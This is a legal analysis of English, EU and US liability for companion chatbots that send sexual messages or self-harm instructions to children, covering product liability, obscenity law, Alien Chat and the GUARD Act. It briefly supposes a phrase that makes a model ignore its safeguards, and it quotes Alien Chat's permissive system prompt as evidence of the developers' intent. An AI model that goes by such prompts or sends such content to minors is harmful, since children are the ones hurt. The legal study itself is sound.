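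Even so, self-harm instructions look like a fairly easy case of a defect. Under section 3, the court considers how the producer marketed the product, any warnings, and what people might reasonably be expected to do with it. An operator that presents a bot as a friend and lets 13-year-olds use it can expect some of them to talk about hurting themselves. The public is surely entitled to expect that the bot will not tell them how. A warning that replies may be inaccurate would not help the operator, because accurate instructions are more dangerous. An adults-only label might help, unless children were well known to get round it.

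Under *Wilkes*, the operator could reply that no filter is perfect and that a stricter one would cut off children who need to talk. This is a fair defence of a bot that discusses self-harm with a distressed child, but it is not a reason for the bot to be able to give instructions for self-harm.

Proof is the bigger problem. If a court wanted a comparison like the one in *Hastings*, the family would need to know how often this bot and its rivals send such messages, and the operators hold those figures. The comparison would also not help the family if all companion bots were equally bad. They would then have to persuade the court that the public is entitled to something better than anyone currently sells.

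The operator could also argue that the instructions are merely bad advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, because the advice was separate from the paper it was printed on. The decision came too late to bind British courts, though they may take it into account. A newspaper is the same object whatever its columnist writes, but a chatbot's whole function is to produce replies, so it is harder to call them separate from the product.

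### Psychiatric injury and lesser harm

Physical self-harm is personal injury. The Act's definition also includes any "impairment of a person's physical or mental condition", so a psychiatric illness such as depression should count. Distress, shame or a few weeks of bad sleep probably would not, because English courts normally require a recognised illness before awarding damages for mental harm.

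This excludes much of the harm the sexual messages might do. A child who finds them frightening but does not become ill has no claim. If the child does become ill, an expert must link the illness to the bot, which is difficult when the child turned to the bot because they were already lonely or depressed.

If the child died by suicide, the operator might argue that the child's own act caused the death. That argument failed in *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), where the House of Lords held an employer liable for the suicide of a man who had become severely depressed after an accident at work. But the damages for a child's death are too low to deter a large operator. The parents could recover funeral costs and a fixed sum for bereavement, which the government set at £15,120 in 2020. They could seldom recover for their own psychiatric illness, because in *Paul v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust* (2024)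 the Supreme Court generally limited such claims to relatives who were present at an accident or its immediate aftermath. This would generally exclude a parent who found the messages on a phone a week later.

### Is an unpredictable message an undiscoverable defect?

An operator might invoke the development-risks defence by arguing that nobody could have predicted the message. The blood service similarly argued that it could not have discovered the virus in any particular bag. Burton held that the defence covers only unknown risks. A producer that knows of a risk and keeps supplying the product is liable if that risk results in harm.

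Developers have known for years that language models sometimes produce harmful text. On Burton's reasoning, it does not matter that they cannot predict when this will happen. The operator in the no-knowledge version could not rely on its own staff's ignorance either, because the defence depends on what producers in general could have discovered. The Act would not excuse that operator for having been careful, though negligence law might.

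The defence could still apply to a new kind of failure. Suppose researchers discover that a harmless-looking phrase makes a model ignore its safeguards, and no one could have discovered this earlier. An operator whose bot harmed a child a month before the discovery has a good defence. If the harm comes a month after the discovery, the defence depends on when the operator "supplied" the bot. It still applies if supply happened once, when the child signed up, but not if the operator supplies the bot afresh with each update or conversation. The Law Commission raises a related concern, that claimants may have no remedy for defects that arise in a product after its supply.

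### What the Law Commission proposes

The Commission considers the Act "no longer fit for purpose". In its terms of reference, it points out that AI is opaque even to its developers, and that it is hard to establish what safety people are entitled to expect from a system that acts autonomously and adapts. Claimants struggle with older products too. Freshfields' *Changes on the horizon* quotes the Commission's earlier finding that people have had difficulty bringing successful claims under the present rules.

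The Commission opened a public consultation on 8 October 2026. Its project page, *Product liability*, lists the main provisional proposals, several of which would change the result in the test scenario:

- "Product" would include software and AI systems, however delivered, as well as the design features of social media and other online platforms.
- A court could presume a defect in cases with exceptional evidential difficulties, and the producer would have to disprove it.
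- There would be a new framework for compensating psychiatric harm.
- The long-stop would restart when a producer substantially modified a product, and would be 25 years for harm that is slow to appear.

The wording on platforms resembles the distinction between design and content in *Garcia*, because it covers a platform's features but apparently not what users post there. The list includes AI systems without that restriction, so a family suing over a chatbot might be able to rely on the messages themselves, without tracing them to a missing age check or filter. The presumption of defect would help the family nearly as much, because the operator would have to explain a model that the family cannot examine.

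The Commission would keep the existing defences but update them for digital products. Its update to the development-risks defence will matter a good deal to operators.

Any reform is still some way off. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report late that year. Ministers would then have to accept the recommendations and Parliament would have to pass them, and the changes would probably apply only to future products. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government used the October Budget to promise a consultation in 2027 that will build on the Commission's work, but that consultation concerns insecure software, not what chatbots write to children.

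### The EU directive and the 2025 Act

The EU has already made the change in Directive 2024/2853, which names software as a product. Its preamble makes clear that this includes AI systems that run in the cloud. Member states must apply the directive to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It covers medically recognised psychological harm, lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and allows a court to presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Like the Commission's proposals, it extends the long-stop to 25 years for latent injuries. The preamble also says that information is not a product, so operators in the EU can still argue that a harmful message is only information.

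Northern Ireland still follows some EU law on goods under the post-Brexit trade arrangements, and CMS's *Product Liability reform* reports that Northern Ireland will implement the directive by the same date. A child in Belfast may then have a strict liability claim against the operator of a new chatbot that a child in Liverpool who receives the same messages does not have.

The UK's Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers make safety rules for products, which it defines as tangible items that result from a method of production. Ministers could use the Act to require tests of the talking teddy bear, but not of a chatbot that exists only as an app. The Act also does not change strict product liability, according to Baker McKenzie (2026).

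### Calls for testing before release

In autumn 2026, two parliamentary committees called for the law to treat AI more like physical products, which makers must show to be safe before selling them. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that powerful developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems. The committee wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. In the test scenario, that could be the developer, the operator or both, depending on who could have fixed the fault.

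The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, deals with testing more directly. It identifies ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI safety, including safety evidence before release, independent verification of companies' claims, a power to stop unsafe systems, and liability and redress. It focuses mainly on the most capable AI models, but a companion bot can do a great deal of harm with a fairly ordinary model, so rules that applied only above some level of capability could miss it.

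Compulsory testing would also affect claims for compensation, because *Wilkes* allows a court to consider whether a product met official standards. An operator would find it hard to defend a bot that had failed a test. If the bot had passed, the operator's defence would be stronger, even if the test was too small to justify that. For example, if a bot gives self-harm instructions in one conversation in 10,000, a tester who ran 5,000 simulated conversations would have about a 61% chance of never seeing them.

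## Tesco v Brent and the English offences of supplying harmful material to children

English courts can sometimes convict a company whose directors knew nothing of the offence, most readily when the business has sold something to a child. But in most of these cases an employee served the child in person.

### What the cashier knew

In *Tesco Stores v Brent London Borough Council* (1993), a supermarket cashier sold a video with an 18 certificate to a 14-year-old boy. The council prosecuted Tesco under section 11 of the *Video Recordings Act 1984*, which makes it an offence to supply a video to anyone below the age on its certificate. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the seller knew the buyer's age, but the seller has a defence if it proves that it "neither knew nor had reasonable grounds to believe" that the buyer was too young.

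The cashier had reasonable grounds to believe that the boy was under 18. Tesco argued that this was irrelevant because the accused was the company, whose directors knew nothing of the boy, and under the rule in *Tesco v Nattrass* only the state of mind of those who direct a company counts as the company's own.

The High Court rejected the argument. According to the Law Commission's *Corporate Criminal Liability Options Paper*, the court held that the relevant knowledge was that of "the employee through whom the company effects a supply". Directors of a supermarket chain almost never know who the customer at the till is, so on Tesco's reading the offence would have been useless against large companies. The court did not believe that Parliament had wanted to punish a lone shopkeeper and let a big chain go free.

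The Commission doubts that this reasoning extends far. It suits an offence with one narrow purpose, such as keeping adult videos from children, but courts have refused to apply it to fraud, which can happen in a company in many ways. The Commission would prefer Parliament to write the rule into the offence. Its example is a 2015 Act on specialist printing equipment, under which a company knows a fact about a supply if "a person who has responsibility within the body for the supply" knows it. A similar rule for chatbots would fit the known-risk version of the test scenario, because the head of product is responsible for the supply and had seen the test results.

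Later in 1993, Parliament added a general defence to the Video Recordings Act, in section 14A. The accused must prove that someone else's act or default caused the offence, and that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to prevent offences by people under its control. A supermarket that trains its cashiers properly can now blame a cashier who ignores the training. If a chatbot operator had the same defence, it could not blame its bot, which is not a person, but it might blame the model's developer. It could cite a case in which W H Smith had sold a magazine with an unclassified CD-ROM. According to LCCSA's *Harrow London Borough Council v W H Smith Trading Ltd* (2001), a summary by a London solicitors' association, the retailer did not have to make its own checks on everything the magazine's supplier sent.

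In *Croydon v Pinch A Pound* (2010), the High Court held that a company relying on this kind of defence must also make sure that staff follow its precautions and that the precautions remain adequate. The case concerned a corner shop that had sold a utility knife to a 15-year-old after about 35 years with a clean record. The shop kept a book for recording refused sales, but staff often failed to fill it in properly. An operator that tested its filter at launch but never retested it after updating the model would be in much the same position.

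Some offences give shopkeepers no such defence. In *Harrow v Shah* (1999), an employee in a newsagent's sold a National Lottery ticket to a 13-year-old who he believed was at least 16. The owners had told their staff to ask for proof of age when in doubt. Magistrates acquitted the owners, but the High Court held that selling a lottery ticket to a child under 16 was a strict liability offence. Mr Justice Mitchell accepted that strict liability was a heavy burden on honest shopkeepers, but thought it would make them more vigilant.

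### When there is no cashier

Section 11 covers only recordings of moving pictures, so it does not apply to a chatbot that sends text. But suppose Parliament created a similar offence for chatbots, with the same defence about age.

Nobody at the operator sees the child, so if *Tesco v Brent* merely transfers an employee's knowledge to the company, there is none to transfer, and the operator has a defence that a corner shop would lack. But a court that refused to let a large company escape liability because its directors were ignorant might also refuse to let one escape because no cashier was involved. It could look for "reasonable grounds" in the operator's records. A child would have supplied such grounds by giving a true date of birth at sign-up or telling the bot about being in Year 8, but might not have if they lied about their age and wrote like an adult.

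The closest English case to this one concerns gambling machines. In 2016, Blackpool Council prosecuted the bookmaker Stan James after 15- and 16-year-olds on a test visit played the machines in a shop without the staff noticing them. Section 46 of the Gambling Act 2005 makes it an offence to invite, cause or permit a child or young person to gamble. The company argued that it could not permit something it did not know about. Kolvin, the barrister who drafted the council's argument, reports in *Children gaming* that the district judge disagreed. The judge held that "permit" in this offence meant "fail to prevent", and that the offence was one of strict liability. His ruling came from the lowest level of the criminal courts and sets no binding precedent, but he reasoned it carefully and relied heavily on *Harrow v Shah*.

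The Gambling Act also has a defence about age, but it is harder to prove than the one in the Video Recordings Act. A bookmaker must prove that it took all reasonable steps to find out the customer's age and reasonably believed that the customer was an adult. The defence fails if no one noticed the child, because then no one formed a belief about the child's age. A video seller only has to prove that it had no reason to think the buyer was a child, which is easier if no one was looking. Parliament's choice between these wordings could therefore make a chatbot offence much tougher or much weaker.

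### Strict about age or strict about content?

Many statutes do not mention a mental element, so the courts must decide whether Parliament meant the offence to be strict. They start by presuming that it did not. In the leading case, *Sweet v Parsley* (1970), a teacher had let rooms in a farmhouse to tenants who smoked cannabis there without her knowledge. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, quashed her conviction for being concerned in the management of premises used for smoking cannabis. Lord Reid said that courts presume Parliament does not want to criminalise people who were "in no way blameworthy".

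In *Gammon v Attorney General of Hong Kong* (1985), a case about unsafe building work, the Privy Council set out when courts can displace the presumption that an offence requires a mental element. The statute must rule out that element expressly or by necessary implication. It must also deal with a matter of social concern, such as public safety, and strict liability must serve its purpose by making people more careful. The presumption is especially strong for offences that are "truly criminal", as opposed to regulatory rules backed by a fine.

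*Hounslow v Aslim* (2018) shows how harsh the result can be. The owner of a hair studio needed a parent's written consent before his staff could pierce a child under 16. A 14-year-old girl showed him a photo card that gave her age as over 16. He also telephoned a man he believed was her father, who said she was over 16, but the man was a friend of hers. Magistrates acquitted the owner because he had taken all reasonable steps. The High Court held that those steps were irrelevant because the offence was regulatory, carried only a fine and protected children's health. The prosecutor therefore only had to prove the girl's real age.

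Courts are more reluctant to impose strict liability when an offence carries a long prison sentence. In *B v DPP* (2000), a 15-year-old boy was charged with inciting a child under 14 to an act of gross indecency after he repeatedly asked a 13-year-old girl for oral sex. The statute did not mention mistakes about age, but the House of Lords held that he was not guilty if he honestly believed she was 14 or over, even if the belief was unreasonable.

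*R v G* (2008) reached the opposite result. A 15-year-old boy had sex with a girl of 12 who, by his account, had told him she was 15. He pleaded guilty to raping a child under 13, an offence under the Sexual Offences Act 2003 that applies even if the child agreed. The House of Lords held that his belief was no defence. Parliament had written a reasonable-belief test into the Act's offences against older children and left it out of this one. The House also held that strict liability did not breach the right to a fair trial, which governs how courts try people, not what Parliament makes a crime. In *R v Brown* (2013), the Supreme Court took the same approach to an older Northern Irish offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

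In *R v G*, even a very serious offence against a child was strict, but only about the girl's age. Lord Hoffmann pointed out that the sexual act itself still had to be intentional. The shop cases have the same limit. Tesco's cashier knew she was selling a video, and the newsagent's employee knew he was selling a lottery ticket, so they were wrong or careless only about the buyers' ages.

A companion chatbot presents the opposite problem, because its operator may know that 13-year-olds use it but not what it will write to them. An offence with strict liability as to age does not help a prosecutor much here. If the operator did not know what the chatbot would write, the prosecutor needs an offence that also has strict, or nearly strict, liability as to content.

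### Obscenity without intent

The Obscene Publications Act 1959 comes closest. Section 2 makes it an offence to publish an obscene article, whether or not for gain, and an individual can go to prison for up to five years. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the publisher meant to corrupt anyone, because the courts look at the article's likely effect.

An article is obscene if, taken as a whole, it tends to "deprave and corrupt" the people likely to read, see or hear it. This legal meaning is both narrower and wider than the everyday one. In 1971, the Court of Appeal quashed the obscenity convictions of the editors of *Oz*, an underground magazine, because the trial judge had let the jury think that "obscene" could simply mean repulsive or filthy. Ormerod and Laird (2021) explain in *Obscene communication and publication offences* that an article may also be obscene without being disgusting.

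Because the test depends on the likely readers, a message that would be harmless to adults may be obscene when sent to a 13-year-old. In *DPP v A and BC Chewing Gum* (1968), prosecutors charged a company over cards of violent battle scenes that it sold with bubble gum. The High Court held that the magistrates should have heard from child psychiatrists about the cards' effect on children. The case also shows that the Act can cover non-sexual material. In *R v Skirving* (1985), the Court of Appeal upheld a conviction over a pamphlet on how to take cocaine. A prosecutor could use that decision to argue that instructions for self-harm are obscene too, although that argument would be weaker than one about sexual messages.

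### Whether the operator publishes an article

The Act defines an article as anything "containing or embodying matter to be read or looked at", and since 1994 a person has been able to publish one by transmitting electronically stored data. Two appeals have applied these definitions to the internet.

*R v Perrin* (2002) concerned a pornographic website with a free preview page open to anyone and further pages for paying subscribers. The jury convicted Stephane Perrin over the preview page but acquitted him over the others, and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. It was enough that vulnerable people, including the young, were likely to see the page, and the prosecution did not have to prove that any had. A police officer's visit to the page counted as publication. The prosecution also did not have to show that the main steps in publishing the page took place in England, which would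 matter for a chatbot on American servers.

In *R v Smith (Gavin)* (2012), police had found nine logs of online chats on Smith's computer, in which he and another person described fantasies of abusing young children. The trial judge thought the chats were like two people talking privately in a room and stopped the case. 5SAH's *The Obscene Publication Act and the internet* (2012), an analysis by a barristers' chambers, records the defence's argument that Parliament had never expressly brought internet chat within the Act. The Court of Appeal held that sending stored data to a single recipient was publication. An operator therefore cannot rely on the fact that only one child saw the message.

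A generated reply is probably an article, since the Act does not require a human author and the operator's server holds the text, at least briefly, before sending it to the child's phone. Companion apps also normally keep the conversation so that the user can scroll back.

It is a little less clear whether the operator "publishes" the reply, because nobody at the operator chose the words, whereas Perrin and Smith both knew what was in the material they put online. The operator could also argue that the text did not exist until the child asked for it. But a website also sends its pages automatically when a visitor requests them. In *R v Taylor* (1995), a photographic processor who printed customers' obscene pictures and returned them was guilty of publishing, so producing something to a customer's order does not take it outside the Act.

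The best evidence against the operator is the defence in section 2(5) of the Act, under which a publisher is not guilty if it proves that it "had not examined the article" and had no reasonable cause to suspect that publishing it would be an offence. The defence would be pointless if publishing an article required having read it. Parliament presumably had booksellers and distributors in mind, but an operator that sends millions of unread messages is in a similar position.

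### The unread message as a defence

In the test scenario, the operator can easily prove that no employee examined the messages. The case would then depend on whether it could also prove that it had no reasonable cause to suspect the messages.

Suppose, as before, that tests produced harmful messages in one conversation in 10,000. The operator will say that it had no reason to suspect this conversation, which had a 99.99% chance of being harmless. A prosecutor could compare the operator to a bookseller who stocks 10,000 books and knows that one is obscene, but not which. If he sells them all without looking, he can hardly say that he had no cause to suspect what he was selling. The analogy is imperfect because the bookseller could read his stock in advance, while a bot's next reply does not exist yet, but the operator can have software check each reply before sending it. The prosecutor's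 argument is stronger, and a court should accept it at least where the operator knew about the risk and had a practical way of checking.

In the known-risk version, the company would then probably be convicted if the jury found the messages obscene and the court treated the head of product's suspicions as the company's. *Tesco v Brent* supports treating them that way, since the 1959 Act also has a fairly narrow purpose and would do little against large publishers if only their directors' suspicions counted.

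The outcome of the no-knowledge version of the defence is harder to predict. It depends on whether the operator had reasonable cause for suspicion, so ignorance alone does not protect an operator that never ran any tests. If it markets the bot as a girlfriend, for example, it has every reason to suspect that the bot will flirt. An operator that tested carefully, filtered the output and found nothing wrong has a good defence.

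It is doubtful whether prosecutors would bring such a case, because they seldom charge anyone over text alone. In 2009, they dropped *R v Walker*, over a violent sexual story about a pop group, after an expert explained that people would find it only by searching for that kind of material. The same could not be said of a message sent directly to a child. The Crown Prosecution Service's 2019 guidance would not help a companion app that admits 13-year-olds, because it generally advises against prosecuting lawful, consensual sexual material if the likely audience is over 18, and it tells prosecutors to consider what the publisher did to keep children out.

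### Offences that need a human mind

Prosecutors have more obvious charges for what the bot wrote, but these are poorly suited to an operator that did not intend the bot to write it.

| Offence | What the prosecutor must prove | Result in the test scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual communication with a child (Sexual Offences Act 2003, section 15A) | An adult intentionally communicated with a child under 16 for sexual gratification, without reasonably believing the child was 16 | Fails in every version, since the operator's motive is commercial |
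| Encouraging suicide (Suicide Act 1961, section 2) | An act capable of encouraging or assisting suicide, and an intention to do so | Fails even if the child dies, because knowing of a risk is not intention |
| Encouraging serious self-harm (created by the Online Safety Act) | The same, for serious self-harm | Fails for the same reason |
| Grossly offensive or indecent messages (Communications Act 2003, section 127) | The sender meant the message to be offensive, or was aware that it might be | Fails without knowledge; arguable if the head of product knew of the risk |
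| Indecent images of children (Protection of Children Act 1978) | A deliberate act, with knowledge that the image was, or was likely to be, indecent and of a child | Does not cover text |
| AI image generators (Crime and Policing Act 2026) | Making, possessing or supplying a tool for creating child abuse images or fake intimate images | Does not cover text |

If the bot sent pictures as well as text, the two image offences would become relevant, but they might still not cover the operator. LCCSA's *R v (1) Graham Westgarth Smith (2) Mike Jayson* (2002) summarises a ruling that a person who opens an email attachment does not "make" an indecent image if he is unaware that the attachment contains, or is likely to contain, one. An operator whose bot generated such an image without anyone's knowledge would make the same argument.

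The 2026 offences concern the tool, so a prosecutor does not have to trace any particular image to a human decision. According to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), they apply to companies as well as individuals. For child abuse images, however, the tool must have been "made or adapted" for that use. This describes a model that an offender has trained on abuse images rather than a companion bot that occasionally produces one.

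Some of these offences would fit better if a human had set the bot up to do harm. A person who programs a bot to urge teenagers to cut themselves is using it as a tool, as they might use a letter, and the intention that is otherwise missing is easy to find in that person.

### Alien Chat

Chinese prosecutors used this kind of evidence against the two developers of Alien Chat, a companion app. In September 2025, the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months for producing obscene material for profit. ComplexDiscovery's *When AI Becomes Accomplice* reports that the app had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom paid, and had collected more than 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000) in membership fees.

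The court examined 12,495 chat segments from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of them, or 29%, as obscene. That share may not hold for users who had not paid, but it shows that the obscene chats were not rare accidents. The system prompt, the standing instructions that the developers had written for the underlying model, mattered more to the verdict. In it, the developers had written that "explicit sexual content is allowed" and that the bot could be "unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". The court treated these lines as proof of intent. The developers' review process covered the characters' backgrounds but not the conversations.

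The Chinese verdict has no force in England, and China bans pornography that is legal for British adults. But similar evidence would help an English prosecutor. An operator that had written such a prompt and let 13-year-olds use the bot could not credibly claim under the 1959 Act that it had no cause to suspect what the bot would send. A charge of sexual communication with a child would still fail if the operator's only purpose was to sell subscriptions.

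The known-risk version of the test scenario is less clear-cut than Alien Chat, because the head of product ignored a danger but did not ask for it. In a real case, it could be hard to tell the two apart. An instruction to be "flirtatious and never refuse" does not mention sex, and an operator might write it to keep the bot from sounding prim. The Alien Chat developers similarly say they only wanted livelier conversations that would meet users' emotional needs.

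The developers have appealed to the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court. By early 2026, the court had postponed the hearing to obtain expert opinions on what caused the obscene replies. The defence says that the foreign models behind the app were prone to explicit replies anyway, and it wants experts to test whether the same prompts necessarily produce pornography. It would be more informative to run the same conversations with and without the disputed lines. If the bot wrote just as much obscene text without them, the lines did not cause it, though they would still be evidence of what the developers wanted.

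## Smith v. California and the limits on strict criminal liability for speech

In *Smith v. California* (1959), the US Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles obscenity ordinance because it made booksellers liable even if they did not know what was in the books they sold. In England, the Obscene Publications Act gives publishers a defence if they had not examined the material and had no reason to suspect it was obscene. *Smith* is the main obstacle in the US to convicting an operator for what its chatbot wrote without proving that anyone at the company knew about it.

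### The bookseller who had not read the book

The ordinance in *Smith v. California* made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a shop that sold books. Eleazer Smith sold a pulp novel called *Sweeter Than Life*. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case, a court sentenced him to 30 days in jail although he had never read it. The Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that the book was obscene, but reversed the conviction because the offence did not require scienter, or guilty knowledge, which here meant knowing what the book contained.

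Justice William Brennan accepted that the First Amendment does not protect obscene books, but he worried about the effect of strict liability on other books. A bookseller who can go to jail for a book he has not read will stock only books he has inspected, and nobody can inspect very many. The public would then lose many books that no legislature could have banned directly. By contrast, Brennan reasoned, a state may hold a grocer strictly liable for bad food, because it is constitutional for a law to make grocers so cautious that they also throw out some safe food.

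The ruling is limited. Brennan said that a prosecutor did not need a witness who saw the bookseller read the book, since a jury could infer knowledge from the circumstances. He also declined to decide what mental element would be enough for a conviction, or whether a state could sometimes require a bookseller to investigate. The Court later agreed to hear two cases about the standard, as Justice John Harlan recalled in his dissent in *Redrup v. New York* (1967), but it decided them on other grounds. In *Hamling v. United States* (1974), the Court held that a defendant must know the nature of the material but need not know that it is legally obscene.

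### An operator is not a bookseller

Smith had not written the novel and could learn its contents only by reading it. A chatbot's operator can test the bot before release and have software check its replies, so the operator does not face Smith's choice between reading everything and selling very little.

But Brennan's argument depends on how much lawful speech people lose when a publisher tries to avoid conviction, not on who wrote the book. Filters can cause the same loss because they make mistakes. In the earlier example, 100 conversations in a million are harmful and a filter stops 90 of them. Suppose it also spoils 2% of the harmless conversations, or about 20,000, while a much stricter filter stops 99 harmful ones but spoils 20% of the harmless ones, or about 200,000. (The numbers are invented.) The stricter filter stops nine more harmful conversations but spoils about 180,000 more harmless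 ones, some of them with distressed children who needed to talk.

If the offence required recklessness, an operator could defend the moderate filter as a reasonable choice. Under strict liability it would still be guilty of ten offences, so it would have good reason to choose the strict filter or exclude children altogether. Brennan's worry therefore still applies, though less strongly to a company that can test and filter than to a bookseller.

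The *Smith* argument against strict liability is weaker still if the operator knows which users are children, because it can then apply the strict filter only to them. All of this assumes that a bot's replies are speech, which the judge in *Garcia* left open. If they are not, the operator is much closer to the grocer in Brennan's opinion, who can be held strictly liable for the food he sells.

### How much knowledge is enough

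The Supreme Court has accepted a lower threshold when the customer is a child. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), it upheld the conviction of a luncheonette owner who had sold two magazines with pictures of nude women to a 16-year-old boy. The Court held that a state may treat material as obscene for minors even if adults have a right to buy it. The New York statute punished only "knowing" sales, but defined that to include having reason to know what the material contained and how old the buyer was. A seller had a defence if he made an honest mistake about the buyer's age after a reasonable attempt to check it.

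"Reason to know" sounds like negligence, and a similar offence would suit the known-risk version of the test scenario very well. But the Court did not clearly approve a pure negligence standard, because it relied on an earlier New York ruling that only sellers "in some manner aware" of the material's character were guilty. The statute also covered only material that the defendant could reasonably examine. For a chatbot, examination would have to include examination by software.

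*United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994) concerned the age of performers rather than customers. A video dealer had sold films that the actress Traci Lords made before she was 18. The Court read the word "knowingly" in the federal child pornography statute as covering the performer's age, because a law with no such requirement would raise serious constitutional doubts. Without that reading, the statute could have covered a courier who did not know what was in the parcel. In a footnote, however, the Court said it made sense to put the risk of a mistake about age on producers, who can check. A chatbot operator can ask account holders for proof of age, so in this respect it is more like a producer than a courier.

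The most recent ruling on the mental element is *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), which involved a man who sent a singer hundreds of unwanted Facebook messages. The Court held that a state can't convict someone of making threats merely because a reasonable person would have found the messages threatening. The prosecutor must show that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the messages as threats of violence.

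*Counterman* did not overrule *Ginsberg*, and it concerned threats between adults rather than sexual material for children. Still, a legislature that wants its chatbot offence to survive a First Amendment challenge would be wise to require recklessness. This would add little to the prosecution's burden in the known-risk version, because the head of product had read the test results.

The Court took a different approach in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), because the Texas age-check law regulates access to a website and does not punish anyone for a particular picture. The North Dakota Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Impacts on Children* (2026), a briefing for state lawmakers, explains that a law that targets speech for its content must normally pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and narrow tailoring. The Court applied the easier test of intermediate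 scrutiny to the Texas law, because adults have no right to avoid proving their age before seeing material that is obscene for minors, and the burden on them was incidental.

This was a marked change from *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), in which the Court struck down a federal ban on sending indecent material to minors online because the ban suppressed too much speech that adults had a right to receive.

### Two existing federal crimes

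Federal prosecutors do not need a new statute if they can show that someone at the operator had the knowledge an existing one requires. Section 230 does not bar federal criminal prosecutions.

18 U.S.C. 1470 makes it a crime to use the internet to knowingly transfer obscene matter to a person under 16, "knowing that such other individual has not attained the age of 16 years". The maximum sentence is ten years. Text can be obscene, but only if it describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, appeals to a prurient interest in sex and lacks serious value. The section does not cover the self-harm instructions in the test scenario, and it probably does not cover mild sexual flirtation.

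The words "such other individual" refer to a particular child. The head of product in the known-risk version expects the bot to send sexual messages to some children, but has never heard of this one. A date of birth in a database is not human knowledge either if no employee has read it. A prosecutor could argue wilful blindness, which American courts treat as equivalent to knowledge, but must show that the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. This argument might work for age if the company avoided asking because it expected the answer, but it is much harder to make for content if only one conversation in 10,000 goes wrong.

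The case becomes realistic if a moderator reads some of the messages, sees that the user is 13 and leaves the account running. Under the American rule of respondeat superior, a fairly junior employee's knowledge may be enough to convict the company. This could discourage operators from having moderators read messages, which is a bad incentive when users include children.

Enticement under 18 U.S.C. 2422(b) carries a prison sentence of ten years to life. The defendant must knowingly persuade, induce, entice or coerce someone under 18 to engage in prostitution or in sexual activity for which any person could be charged with a crime. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the defendant must know the child's age and whether the activity must involve physical contact, so sexual role-play in text may fall outside the statute. A bot that urges a child to send sexual photographs is a clearer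 case, because Congress has defined such sexual activity to include producing child pornography.

In either case, a human must have knowingly done the persuading. The head of product disregarded a risk that the bot would entice children, which is very different from knowingly enticing a child. The charge would fit an operator that had deliberately set its bot to get sexual pictures from teenagers, but it fits neither version of the test scenario.

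### The GUARD Act

In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025*, or GUARD Act, which addresses chatbots directly and would create two federal crimes. In the version amended by the Senate Judiciary Committee, the first is making a chatbot publicly available "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact that" it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or erotically describes such conduct to them. The second has the same mental element and covers a chatbot that "solicits, induces, or coerces" minors to commit suicide, injure themselves or commit imminent violence. Both carry a maximum fine of $250,000 per offence and no prison sentence.

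The criminal conduct is releasing the bot, so a prosecutor does not have to show that anyone knew of a particular message or child. This removes the difficulty with section 1470. In the known-risk version, the operator would probably be guilty because it expected about a hundred sexual conversations with children and released the bot anyway. In the no-knowledge version, the operator would not be guilty because nobody who worked there saw the risk.

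The self-harm offence may not cover a bot that answers a child's question about how to cut herself, because the bot has arguably not solicited or induced anything. The original bill used the broader words "encourages" and "promotes", but those are constitutionally risky. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), a man had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged people to kill themselves. Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on advising or encouraging suicide but upheld its ban on assisting suicide, which can cover speech. An offence of giving a child instructions for self-harm might therefore be easier to defend than one of encouraging it.

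The meaning of "per offense" is also unclear. If each release is one offence, an operator whose chatbot has a hundred harmful conversations faces a fine of at most $250,000, which a large company could treat as a cost of doing business. If each conversation is an offence, the maximum is $25 million. The first reading seems more natural because the bill punishes making the chatbot available.

The amended bill (Hawley's substitute text, 2026) also contains civil duties. Operators of AI companions would have to verify that each user is an adult and exclude anyone under 18. The US Attorney General could seek up to $250,000 for each violation. State attorneys general could ask a court to stop violations, but the bill gives families no right to sue.

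Most published objections address the bill as Hawley first wrote it. EFF, a digital rights group, called it "a sprawling surveillance and censorship regime" that could impose age checks on nearly every public chatbot. In *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights*, the Reason Foundation objected that the crimes rested on a vague standard and punished design choices that might lead to harm, whether or not they did. It also objected that parents could not overrule the ban on companions. Civil libertarians told The Record that steep fines would make companies overcorrect and keep minors away from even basic AI tools, which is essentially the argument Brennan made about the bookseller in Smith.

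The committee's amendments address some of these problems. The original sexual offence applied to anyone who designed, developed or made available a chatbot in reckless disregard of the fact that it "poses a risk" of soliciting minors. Every chatbot built on a language model poses some risk, so a cautious company could have read this as a ban on letting minors use one. The amended offence is based on what the chatbot does rather than the risk it poses, and no longer mentions designers and developers. The age checks now apply only to companion chatbots. However, a House of Representatives draft of the *GUARD Act* (2026) keeps the "poses a risk" wording and a maximum fine of $100,000, and the two chambers would have to agree on one text.

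In public, Hawley has defended the bill mostly by pointing to what companies know, telling Fox News that they "know very well that this is going on". If he is right, requiring proof of knowledge or recklessness should not let many of them escape liability. The bill describes protecting children from companions as "a compelling governmental interest", the phrase courts use in strict scrutiny, but strict scrutiny also requires narrow tailoring, which Congress can't establish just by declaring an interest compelling.

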